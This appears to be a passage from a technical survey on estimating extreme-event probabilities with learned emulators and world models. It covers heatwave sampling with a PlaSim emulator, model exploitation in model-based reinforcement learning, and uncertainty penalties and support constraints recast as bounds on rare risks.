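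The learned model was an emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim weather, with a design adapted from Pangu-Weather. The team first ran the emulator alone 50,000 times and counted heatwaves to estimate their return periods. These were wrong even for heatwaves expected once in a few decades, because the emulator got both the average temperature and its variability wrong. In France, it matched PlaSim at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because their curves happened to cross there. Checking only that point would have made the emulator seem accurate far into the tail.

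The emulator simulated heat well beyond the hottest target week in its training data, which averaged 33.0°C in France. It produced these extremes at the wrong rate, whereas the networks in the cyclone experiment that were trained without strong storms could hardly produce any. The team did not run a rare-event sampler inside the emulator, but a correct one would have reached the same wrong return periods with fewer runs.

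They then used the emulator in a different way, which they call AI+RES:

1. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and let them drift apart for 20 days.
2. On 22 July, make 100 emulator forecasts from the current state of each run. The score of a run is its average forecast temperature for the target week.
3. Copy runs with high scores, drop runs with low ones, and adjust the weights. Disturb each copy slightly so that it takes its own course.
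4. Continue the runs in PlaSim, repeating the selection on 27 July and 1 August.
5. At the end of the target week, add up the weights of the PlaSim runs that reached the heatwave threshold.

With 400 runs, the sampler gave accurate return periods up to about 50,000 years in both regions. Plain simulation with 400 PlaSim runs was accurate only up to about 50 years. Extreme value theory, which fits a standard curve to the tail of the same amount of data, gave an uncertainty range that included the right answer, but at around 10,000 years that range was up to four times as wide as the sampler's.

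This comparison is rough for the rarest events, since 50,000 runs should contain about five events with a return period of 10,000 years and only one with a return period of 50,000. Each "year" is also a simulation of the same summer from the same starting state. For France, the team chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. The return periods therefore do not describe French heatwaves in PlaSim's climate as a whole, although the same method could estimate climate-wide return periods if the runs started earlier or from more varied states.

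The reported reductions in computation are measured only in PlaSim runs. For a 10,000-year heatwave in the Midwest, the sampler needed less than a hundredth of the runs that plain simulation would need for the same variance. For France, the reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Each experiment also used 120,000 emulator forecasts, covering about a hundred times as many simulated days as the PlaSim runs. The emulator was only about ten times faster than PlaSim on the team's hardware, so the forecasts probably took more computing time than the runs they guided. Lancelin and colleagues treat that time as negligible because they have much slower climate models in mind, and an emulator can be 10,000 times faster than those.

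### Why ranking tolerates errors that counting does not

The same emulator gave wrong answers when the team counted its heatwaves and helped give right ones when it ranked PlaSim runs. The difference comes from where its errors enter the calculation. Suppose a PlaSim run is in state $x$ on 22 July, and its true chance of ending in a heatwave is $h(x)$. The sampler makes $n$ copies of it on average and gives each copy a weight of $1/n$. PlaSim then simulates every copy to the end, so the expected contribution to the estimate is

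$$n \times \frac{1}{n} \times h(x) = h(x)$$

The emulator determines only $n$, which cancels. When the emulator runs by itself, its own chance $\hat{h}(x)$ replaces $h(x)$, and nothing cancels.

Suppose 40 of the 400 runs are in a state that leads to a heatwave 1% of the time, and the others have no chance of one. The true probability is then 0.001. If an emulator overestimates the 1% chance as 3%, counting its heatwaves gives a probability of 0.003. If we use the emulator only to rank the runs, it still ranks the right 40 highest. Making five copies of each gives 200 PlaSim runs with a 1% chance of a heatwave, so we expect two heatwaves, each with a weight of 1/5. The estimate then averages $2 \times \frac{1}{5} \div 400 = 0.001$, the true probability.

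If the emulator ranks the runs the wrong way round, the estimate is still correct on average, but any single estimate is nearly useless. Suppose only 8 of the 40 runs survive, each with a weight of 5. The expected number of heatwaves is then 0.08, so the average estimate is $0.08 \times 5 \div 400$, which is again 0.001. But 92% of the time there will be no heatwave and the estimate will be zero, and when there is one the estimate will be at least 0.0125.

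Some errors do not affect the ranking. Before each selection, the team subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. If all of the emulator's forecasts are two degrees too warm, or vary half as much as they should, the selection stays the same. These two kinds of error, in the average and in the variability, spoiled the direct count.

Ranking also requires less of the emulator, which only has to identify roughly which PlaSim states are dangerous. Its forecasts start from those states and cover 7 to 17 days, while the direct simulations had to run for 37 days on the emulator's own output.

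This tolerance has limits. The team also tried the standard score for such samplers, the current temperature. It works well for whole hot summers, but it poorly predicts the temperature of a single week ten days away. With this score, the return-period curve flattened out beyond about 100 years, as if PlaSim had an upper limit on heat. The cancellation of $n$ holds for this score too, but the sampler kept dropping the runs that would have produced the hottest weeks, and 400 runs were too few to make up for it. An emulator could cause the same failure if it gave low scores to every run on one route to a heatwave, even though PlaSim can follow that route.

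A milder version of this probably explains the smaller savings in France. The emulator's forecasts of rare heatwaves on 22 July were notably less accurate there than in the Midwest. Lancelin and colleagues suspect this is because the emulator does not receive soil moisture, which PlaSim simulates. When they used PlaSim itself to make the forecasts for France, the estimates varied less.

### How far into the tail anyone could check

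The table lists the rarest event in each experiment and what the researchers could compare it with.

| Experiment | Rarest probability | Plain simulation in the same model | Reference outside the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreck and colleagues, hurricanes | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ per day | Agrees | No rate to compare with |
| Manshausen and colleagues, cyclones near Miami | about $10^{-3}$ per map | Agrees | ERA5, with five detections |
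| Subedi and colleagues, hot and dry Julys | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ per July | Agrees | None |
| Lancelin and colleagues, counting in the emulator | $2\times10^{-5}$ per summer | Was itself the estimate | 50,000 PlaSim runs, disagrees |
| Lancelin and colleagues, ranking PlaSim runs | $2\times10^{-5}$ per summer | Agrees | The same PlaSim runs |

Only the PlaSim emulator could be checked this far into the tail, and it failed. It was a deterministic model trained on a century of simplified weather, and newer emulators with built-in randomness may well do better. But the agreement in the other experiments is not evidence that they do, because a good sampler run in the PlaSim emulator would also have agreed with plain simulation of that emulator. *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026), which presents another diffusion emulator, likewise notes that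 taking more samples reduces the sampling error in its estimates but "cannot correct errors in the emulator".

Physics-based models also have errors in their tails, so a learned model that agrees with PlaSim may not match the real atmosphere. Zhang found that the threshold for the hottest 1% of summer temperatures over land is 13% further above normal in SHiELD, a physics-based model, than in ERA5, and that two emulators trained on SHiELD inherited most of that excess.

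In Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather*, Lancelin explains that the team chose PlaSim because it needs little enough computing for them to verify the method, and that without a ground truth they could not have known whether a prediction was garbage. AI+RES would save the most computing on models that require too much of it to run 50,000 times. With those models, a ranking could miss a route to the event without anyone noticing. The team might not have noticed the flattened curve from the temperature score without the PlaSim runs to compare it with.

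## How does this differ from a planner exploiting its world model?

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt for years with a related problem called model exploitation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to maximize reward. Practice in the real world is slow, so many researchers train the policy inside a learned world model instead. The policy can then learn behavior that earns high rewards only because the model is wrong. A rare-event sampler also searches a learned model for unusual paths, but it uses those paths differently, so only some of what is known about planners applies to it.

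According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term became common after two papers. The first was *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network on recordings of a random player in a Doom game. In the game, monsters shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then trained a controller entirely inside this network. In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way.

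A setting called temperature controls how random the simulated game is. A random player survives about 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so the controller's search does not explain the first row. The model is missing a route to an event that is common in the real game, and a rare-event sampler run in the same model would estimate a near-zero chance of death by fireball.

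The second paper, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a bound on how much a policy's real return (its total reward) can fall short of its return in the model:

$$\text{real return} \ge \text{model return} - 2h\,r_{\max}\Big[2\epsilon_\pi + \gamma h\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\Big]$$

$\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error on the data it learned from, $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected those data, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, which gives an effective horizon of $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon_m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$, the amount subtracted is about 420, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100.

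Janner and colleagues did much better in practice than the bound suggests. They started many short simulations from real recorded states and kept collecting real data as the policy changed. On one of their robot tasks, each simulation ran for 1 to 15 steps. Returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns, so they saw no sign of model exploitation.

A rare-event sampler can't easily copy this method because it needs starting states close to the event, and the record has very few. In the earlier six-level example, only one of 100,000 recorded paths reached the last stage. Short simulations are useful to a planner because it can improve its choices from almost any recorded state.

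Exploitation is still a problem in newer and larger models. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside video models and warns that the models can show a task succeeding when it would fail in reality, which rewards the policy for exploiting the error. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

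### When two models rank policies differently

Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation by comparing two models. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real system and $J_Q(\pi)$ for its expected return in the learned model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_Q(\pi') > J_Q(\pi)$$

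In other words, $\pi$ is better in reality but $\pi'$ looks better in the model.

They prove that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy's action probabilities. Every model is exploitable except one in which all policies earn the same or one that ranks them exactly as reality does. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem.

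The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its return in the two models. If some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the models rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no such change exists, the two returns rise and fall together throughout a small region of policies. Because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, Bhamidipaty and colleagues can show that this agreement extends to all policies, so the rankings are identical.

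The theorem does not say that an optimizer will find the misranked pair, or that choosing the wrong policy would cost much. The researchers acknowledge that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. They therefore define a relaxed version, $\varepsilon$-exploitation, in which both gaps must exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state distribution is within total variation $\delta$ of the real one for every state and action. Then $\varepsilon$-exploitation is impossible if the effective horizon is no longer than

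$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this safe horizon is 101 steps. Returns over that horizon can reach 101, so the guarantee rules out any misranking by more than about 1% of the range on both sides. That is useful to a planner, but the bound $\delta$ has to hold in every state, including those with no data.

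### Planners and samplers on one scale

A single family of distributions includes ordinary simulation, rare-event sampling and a kind of planning. Let $r(x)$ be the total reward of path $x$, and let $b$ be a number that sets how strongly to favour reward. The tilted distribution is

$$q_b(x) = \frac{\hat{p}(x)\,e^{b\,r(x)}}{Z_b}$$

where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability of the path in the learned world model, and $Z_b$ is the total of the numerator over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

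With $b = 0$, this is ordinary simulation. As $b$ grows, paths with high rewards become more common. As $b$ goes to infinity, only the highest-reward path the model can produce remains, however improbable it was.

This limit differs from ordinary planning because it also controls chance. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the difference using the same kind of distribution, with every action equally likely before the tilt. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain, while another earns 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average, so a sensible planner takes the certain reward. With $b = 1$, however, the tilted distribution values the gamble at

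$$\log(0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99) \approx 5.4$$

Among tilted paths that take the gamble, 99.6% win it, because the tilt changes the odds of winning as well as the choice of action. Levine solves this by keeping the model's transition probabilities fixed and letting only the actions change.

Rare-event samplers deliberately change the probabilities of paths. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) describes the tilted distribution as a common choice for importance sampling. The sampler then weights each path by $\hat{p}(x)/q_b(x)$ to undo the tilt. A planner doesn't need this correction because it searches for a good path or policy rather than estimating a probability.

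To condition on an event $A$, set $r(x) = 0$ for paths that reach it and $r(x) = -\infty$ for all others. For any positive $b$, the factor $e^{b\,r(x)}$ is then 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, so

$$q_b(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_A(x)\,\hat{p}(x)}{\hat{p}}$$

This is the perfect but unattainable $g^*$ of importance sampling, with the learned model in place of the real system. The denominator $Z_b$ is now the tail probability $\hat{p}$. A sampler therefore estimates the total probability of all paths that reach the event, while a planner that can choose random outcomes looks for the highest-reward path.

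Rare-event sampling and planning are mathematically close enough for each field to use the other's methods. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulation that produces rare paths in nearly the right proportions. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (Mamede and Coghi, 2026) treats a conditioned process as the original process, keeping only the runs that reach the target. When the noise is weak, solving an optimal-control problem gives the leading behaviour of these rare paths.

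### A one-in-a-billion fault

Suppose a learned model produces three kinds of path. Ordinary paths have reward 0. A genuine extreme event has reward 1 and probability $10^{-6}$ in both the model and the real system. A spurious path has reward 1.2 and probability $10^{-9}$ in the model. The table gives the share of each kind under different tilts.

| Distribution | Ordinary | Genuine event | Spurious path |
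|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| $b = 10$ | 98% | 2% | 0.02% |
| $b = 20$ | 0.2% | 95% | 5% |
| $b = 30$ | almost 0 | 71% | 29% |
| $b = 40$ | almost 0 | 25% | 75% |
| $b = 60$ | almost 0 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Conditioned on reward of at least 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A planner that can choose the outcomes of random events ends up on the spurious path. The sampler estimates the probability of reaching a reward of at least 1 as $1.001\times10^{-6}$. This is only 0.1% too high, because the spurious path adds its own probability of $10^{-9}$ and nothing more.

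Whether an ordinary planner would also choose the spurious path depends on why the path is improbable. If the path requires a one-in-a-billion gust of wind, it adds almost nothing to any policy's expected reward. If it requires an unusual series of actions, the planner can take them. The Doom controller chooses among three moves at each step, so a random player makes any particular series of 19 moves about once in 1.2 billion tries, while a controller can choose that series every time.

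Conversely, a fault can distort a sampler's estimate without affecting a planner. The earlier spurious route of probability $10^{-5}$ made the sampler's estimate 11 times too high, but a planner that controls chance would not choose that route if a genuine path had a higher reward.

The weights protect a sampler only if it draws enough of the paths that matter. In the model with the one-in-a-billion fault, a sampler that used $b = 100$ would almost certainly draw only the spurious path in 1,000 tries. Each draw would have a weight of about $10^{-9}$, so the estimate would be a thousand times too low. Because the weights would all be equal, the standard error would be zero and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. A sampler tuned to find the most extreme paths can get stuck on the same fault as a planner, although here it produces an underestimate.

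### Searching for the worst storm

Some searches look for a bad outcome without choosing a policy or estimating a probability. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used one to turn an ordinary hurricane into a much more dangerous storm. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and hit Nova Scotia. Hurricane Sandy turned west in 2012 and hit the US east coast. The search was for a small change to the atmosphere on 22 September 2022 that would make Fiona behave like Sandy two days later.

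They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines a physics-based solver with learned corrections. It is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change to any part of the starting state would affect the forecast. Their method repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Run the forecast and compare the pressure near Sandy's landfall site with a very low target.
2. Add a penalty for the size of the change to the starting state, and another for rapid changes in the first hour.
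3. Calculate which adjustments to the starting state would reduce the total, and make a small adjustment in that direction.

The size penalty works much like the model probability in the tilted distribution. If errors in the starting state are Gaussian and equally large everywhere, the logarithm of their density falls in proportion to the mean squared change, which the penalty measures. Ignoring the first-hour term, minimizing the total then finds the peak of a tilted distribution, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger $b$.

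| Size penalty, relative to the standard setting | Lowest pressure after two days (hectopascals) |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, so no change allowed (the control) | 976 |
| 10 times | 950 |
| 5 times | 940 |
| Standard | 919 |
| None | 896 |

Sandy's lowest pressure was 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say the user chooses the strength of the penalty, so the table cannot show which of these storms is likely enough to plan for.

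Some evidence suggests that the storm at the standard setting isn't just a fault of one model. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM, run from the same starting state, reached lowest pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. These versions have separately trained corrections, although all learned from ERA5. The same method also produced storms deeper than Sandy from four other hurricanes.

But the main model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The real Fiona had a pressure of about 930 to 935 hectopascals during those two days, far below the 976 at the end of the control forecast. The new storm also needs an extreme dip in the jet stream. Its temperature at one stage was −22°C, colder than the records for that date and hour at two nearby weather stations, −21°C and −20°C. Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tested the storm in a high-resolution traditional model.

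They state that the method gives no probability. They ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same average size, and none came close to the new storm, which puts its probability below about 0.3% within the model, for changes of that kind. The search does not show whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Even a correctly calibrated penalty would give only the peak of the distribution, and the probability also depends on how many other starting states lead to a similar storm. A group of starting states with half the peak density but a thousand times the volume would contribute 500 times as much to the probability.

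A search like this could still help a sampler. If the penalty represented real uncertainty about the starting state, a sampler could draw starting states around the one the search found and weight them, much as Bai and colleagues did with the most likely inputs to a network. The sampler would still estimate the event's probability in NeuralGCM rather than in the atmosphere.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures found by a similar kind of search are real in *DreamTest*. They trained one world model on the logs of an agent learning to control a simulated humanoid and another on the logs of an agent learning to drive. Each model scored 3,000 new test conditions by predicting what would happen, and the researchers then used the original simulator to run the 50 that looked most likely to fail. With ten models averaged together, about 21.5 of the 50 humanoid tests and 12.2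 of the 50 driving tests were new failures. Most of the others were probably false alarms, since a new set of conditions should contain few known failures.

The search is still useful, because when Xu and colleagues reran the logged conditions, only 6.6% of the humanoid conditions and 12.8% of the driving conditions made the finished agent fail. But the 43% and 24% figures are not estimates of the agent's failure rate, because the search selected which conditions to test.

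### Which lessons apply to samplers

Planners and samplers both move away from the training data. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that collected its data, and grew more slowly with more training data. An importance sampler similarly moves away from the data when it shifts its draws towards the event.

A planner selects policies whose returns the model overstates. Similarly, a rare-event sampler finds the event more often along paths that the model makes too likely. A high simulated return or a large number of simulated accidents is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

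As a planner uses more computation, its optimizer may find worse exploits, so the gap between its policy's simulated and real returns can keep growing. A correct rare-event sampler's error instead converges to the fixed gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p$.

Theorems about ranking policies do not bound the gap between the model's probability of a rare event and the real one. Suppose two driving policies have real crash probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the model estimates $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. The model ranks the policies correctly, but both estimates are a thousand times too low. Conversely, if the real probabilities are $1.00\times10^{-6}$ and $1.01\times10^{-6}$ and the model swaps them, it ranks the policies wrongly even though each estimate is within about 1% of the real value.

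The safe horizon does not solve this either. Its proof relies on a bound on the error in each policy's return. If the only reward is 1 when a crash happens, the return is the crash probability, discounted for how late the crash comes. The proof therefore bounds the error in a probability, but only by an absolute amount, like the total variation bound. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and an effective horizon of 100 steps, that bound is 0.98. To guarantee that the model never misranks crash probabilities by more than $10^{-7}$ in either direction, a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk, the safe horizon would be 1.001 steps.

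A planner's exploitation of its model is also much easier to detect than a sampler's error in the tail. Ha and Schmidhuber found in 100 real games that a controller with a simulated score of 2,086 survived for only 193 steps on average. If a sampler reports a crash probability of $10^{-7}$ per drive and the true value is $10^{-6}$, a million real drives would still have a 37% chance of containing no crash.

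## Do uncertainty penalties and support constraints help?

Reinforcement learning has two standard defences against model exploitation. One reduces the policy's reward for visiting states where the model may be wrong, and the other ends the simulation there. Both come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Two groups published them in May 2020.

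Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true one-step error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model cannot exceed its real return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the proof requires $\lambda = 99$, so an estimated error of 0.01 reduces that step's reward by 0.99, almost the maximum.

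Nobody can compute such a $u$ for a real system, so Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and use a substitute for $u$. They train an ensemble of several networks, each fitted separately to the same data. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and they use the largest predicted spread as $u$. They concede that this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees". Other researchers later tried different ensemble-based measures, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes.

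In *MOReL*, Kidambi et al. (2020) divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a simulated path reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, stays there permanently and receives a large negative reward. A pair is known if the model's next-state distribution is guaranteed to be within total variation distance $\alpha$ of the real one. In practice, they train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Such disagreement is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The known region is their version of the support, the region that the data cover well enough for the model to be accurate.

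Both devices helped planners in the original tests. Without HALT, policies often improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training. With HALT, the return in the model never rose far above the real one. Yu and colleagues had more mixed results with the penalty. On one set of recordings of a simulated running robot, it raised the average score from 10 to 63, where 100 is expert level. On similar recordings of a hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56 to 24.

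### Recent results with planners

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested an uncertainty penalty on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They followed a method that Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, developed for real robots. Their world model learned from about six million recorded steps, and the variance among its five predictions at each step measured its uncertainty. With no penalty, the policy earned more reward in the world model and visited more uncertain states. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased, the reward in the world model fell and, as intended, moved closer to the reward in the physics simulator.

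Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that uncertainty penalties are not always worthwhile. Their planner trains without a penalty on simulated paths that often run for hundreds of steps, and uses 100 models to represent what the data leave uncertain. They then added penalties of different sizes and measured the average score on four groups of tasks.

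| Tasks | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 0.04 | $\lambda$ = 0.2 | $\lambda$ = 1 | $\lambda$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Some gains were much larger than the average. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. But penalties consistently hurt performance in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal. The reward there is sparse, so penalties along the way may well outweigh it.

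An example in the same paper shows that a penalty can lead to a worse choice. A player has two slot machines, but the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate is about ten times higher for the second. With a large enough penalty, the player always chooses the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

The tasks that gained most each needed a different $\lambda$, and Ni and colleagues could find the value that worked only by running the policies in the true environment. That is a reasonable way to tune a planner, but there is no comparable test for a one-in-a-million crash probability, so nobody could tune $\lambda$ this way to get an accurate estimate.

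### Why the sign changes for a risk estimate

A planner can avoid uncertain states, though it misses an opportunity if they turn out to be harmless. But a risk estimate describes a system that will enter those states with some probability, whatever the analyst does. If the analyst discards every simulated path that enters them, the analyst is treating all those paths as safe. Real catastrophes may occur in those states, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

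Ending a simulated path early can discourage or encourage leaving the region near the data, depending on the rewards. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a path when it leaves that region and sets its reward to zero from then on. When rewards are positive, this is a penalty because the path loses any later rewards. When the only reward is −1 for a crash, ending the path early gives it the best possible outcome because it can no longer crash.

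In a rare-event sampler, the effect of an uncertainty penalty depends on where it is applied. If a splitting method subtracts the uncertainty from its score function, the estimate still equals $\hat{p}$ on average, but, as with any misleading score, a typical run could give a value far too low. If the analyst deletes the uncertain paths, the estimate converges to a number below $\hat{p}$, and more computation will not correct it. High uncertainty alone is not a reason to think a path is impossible. Schreck and colleagues had independent reasons to think the false storms caused by terrain errors were impossible, so they were right to remove them.

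Both devices can be made cautious for risk. For the penalty, we can adapt a lemma from Yu and colleagues. Let $h(s)$ be the real chance that a path now in state $s$ goes on to cause harm. Then

$$\hat{p} - p = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{model}}[h(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{real}}[h(s')]\Big)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state after $s_t$, and the outer average is over paths simulated in the model. Because $h$ lies between 0 and 1, each term is at most the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. If $u$ is an upper bound on that distance,

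$$p \le \hat{p} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t u(s_t)\right]$$

A cautious planner subtracts the uncertainty from its reward, and a cautious risk estimate adds it to the probability of harm.

This bound is usually much too pessimistic. In the exact formula, an error matters only if it moves probability between states with different chances of harm. Suppose the model misplaces a probability of $10^{-4}$ at every step, but only between states whose chances of harm are $10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. Over 100 steps, the total changes by at most $10^{-8}$. The bound allows for a change of $10^{-2}$, because it has to cover the case where the misplaced probability goes straight to an accident. To do better, we would need to know the chances of harm, $h$, which are what we are trying to estimate.

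### A two-sided bound

The cautious version of HALT gives an interval. Let $A$ be the harm and $U$ the set of states outside the support. A real path either reaches $A$ before it enters $U$, enters $U$ before it reaches $A$, or does neither. (If the harm happens in the same step as the entry, count it as entering $U$ first.) Write $q$ for the real chance that a path goes on to cause harm once it has entered $U$. Then

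$$p = P(A \text{ before } U) + q\,P(U \text{ before } A)$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$P(A \text{ before } U) \;\le\; p \;\le\; P(A \text{ before } U) + P(U \text{ before } A)$$

Both ends depend only on what happens up to the first entry into $U$. A model with the right transition probabilities from every state outside $U$ therefore gives the right value for both, whatever it does inside $U$. Those probabilities include transitions into $U$, so the model must correctly estimate the rate at which paths leave its support.

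Suppose a sampler finds that $P(A \text{ before } U)$ is $2\times10^{-7}$ and $P(U \text{ before } A)$ is $5\times10^{-5}$. Then $p$ lies between $2\times10^{-7}$ and about $5\times10^{-5}$, depending on $q$.

| Share of entries into $U$ that end in harm ($q$) | Real probability of harm ($p$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1% | $7\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10% | $5.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 50% | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ |
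| 100% | $5.02\times10^{-5}$ |

Deleting the uncertain paths gives the first row. An engineer who needs $p$ to be below one in a million would have to show, using evidence from outside the learned model, that at most 1.6% of entries into $U$ end in harm.

Estimating the upper end takes some care, because $U$ may lie in a different direction from $A$. A splitting run that scores paths by how close they are to a crash could miss most of the ways to leave the support, and the upper end would then be too low. It would be safer to do a second run that scores paths by their uncertainty. (Researchers also seek out uncertain states to decide where to collect more data.)

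The closest published result is a theorem by Kidambi and colleagues. Write $J$ for a policy's real return, $\hat{J}$ for its return in the model with HALT, $R_{\max}$ for the largest reward per step, and $T_U$ for the time at which the policy first enters the unknown region in the real system. Their theorem rearranges to

$$\hat{J} - e \;\le\; J \;\le\; \hat{J} + e + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T_U}\right]$$

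where $e$ collects the errors in the starting distribution and inside the known region. The fraction in the last term is the full range of possible returns. If the only thing at stake is one harm with a cost of 1, and there is no discounting, the last term becomes the probability of entering $U$. The theorem is about discounted returns, so the interval for a tail probability is a derivation by the same reasoning and not a result that Kidambi and colleagues state.

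### How wide the interval is

The width of the interval is $P(U \text{ before } A)$. Making $U$ smaller narrows the interval but makes it harder to believe that the model is accurate everywhere outside $U$.

Thresholds designed for planning give very wide intervals. Ni and colleagues set theirs from the uncertainty of the recorded steps, so the 99% setting flags one recorded step in a hundred as too uncertain. If those steps were spread independently, 63% of ordinary 100-step paths would enter $U$. At 99.9%, about 10% still would. To reduce this to the $5\times10^{-5}$ of the example, the threshold could flag only one step in two million, or about three of the six million steps in the ANYmal data. For a bound of one in a million, it could flag only one step in 100 million.

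Planning scores don't help to choose the threshold either. Ni and colleagues got their best results by cutting off a path only when the uncertainty exceeded the highest value in the data. Stricter thresholds did badly because they shorten paths, which makes the planner rely more on its own estimate of later rewards. These results are therefore weak evidence of where the model's crash probabilities stop being accurate.

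The upper end of the interval may also be no better than a simple count. If 60,000 real paths contain no harm, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $5\times10^{-5}$, without any model. The interval can do better when the harm is an unfamiliar combination of familiar steps, as when a record holds thousands of single missed images but no run of twenty. It is also useful when the record comes from a different driving policy than the one under test, since the count then doesn't apply. But if the harm requires a step unlike any in the record, the model adds little.

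If an event has no recorded examples, the harmful states may lie outside the support. Then no path reaches $A$ before $U$, and the lower end is zero.

### Small errors inside the support

So far we have assumed that the model is exactly right outside $U$. Suppose instead that its next-state distribution there is within total variation $\alpha$ of the real one. By the telescoping argument, both ends of the interval can shift by up to $T\alpha$ over $T$ steps. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and $T = 100$, that is 0.01, about 200 times the upper end in the example. The theorem by Kidambi and colleagues has the same weakness. For the same $\alpha$ and a discount factor of 0.99, its error term is about 1% of the range of possible returns, which is acceptable for comparing policies but too large for estimating a one-in-a-million risk.

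A bound on the relative error again works much better. If each real transition probability outside $U$ is within a fraction $\delta$ of the model's, the interval runs from $(1-\delta)^T$ times the old lower end to $(1+\delta)^T$ times the old upper end.

| Relative error per step | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.01% | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ | $5.1\times10^{-5}$ |
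| 1% | $7.3\times10^{-8}$ | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ |
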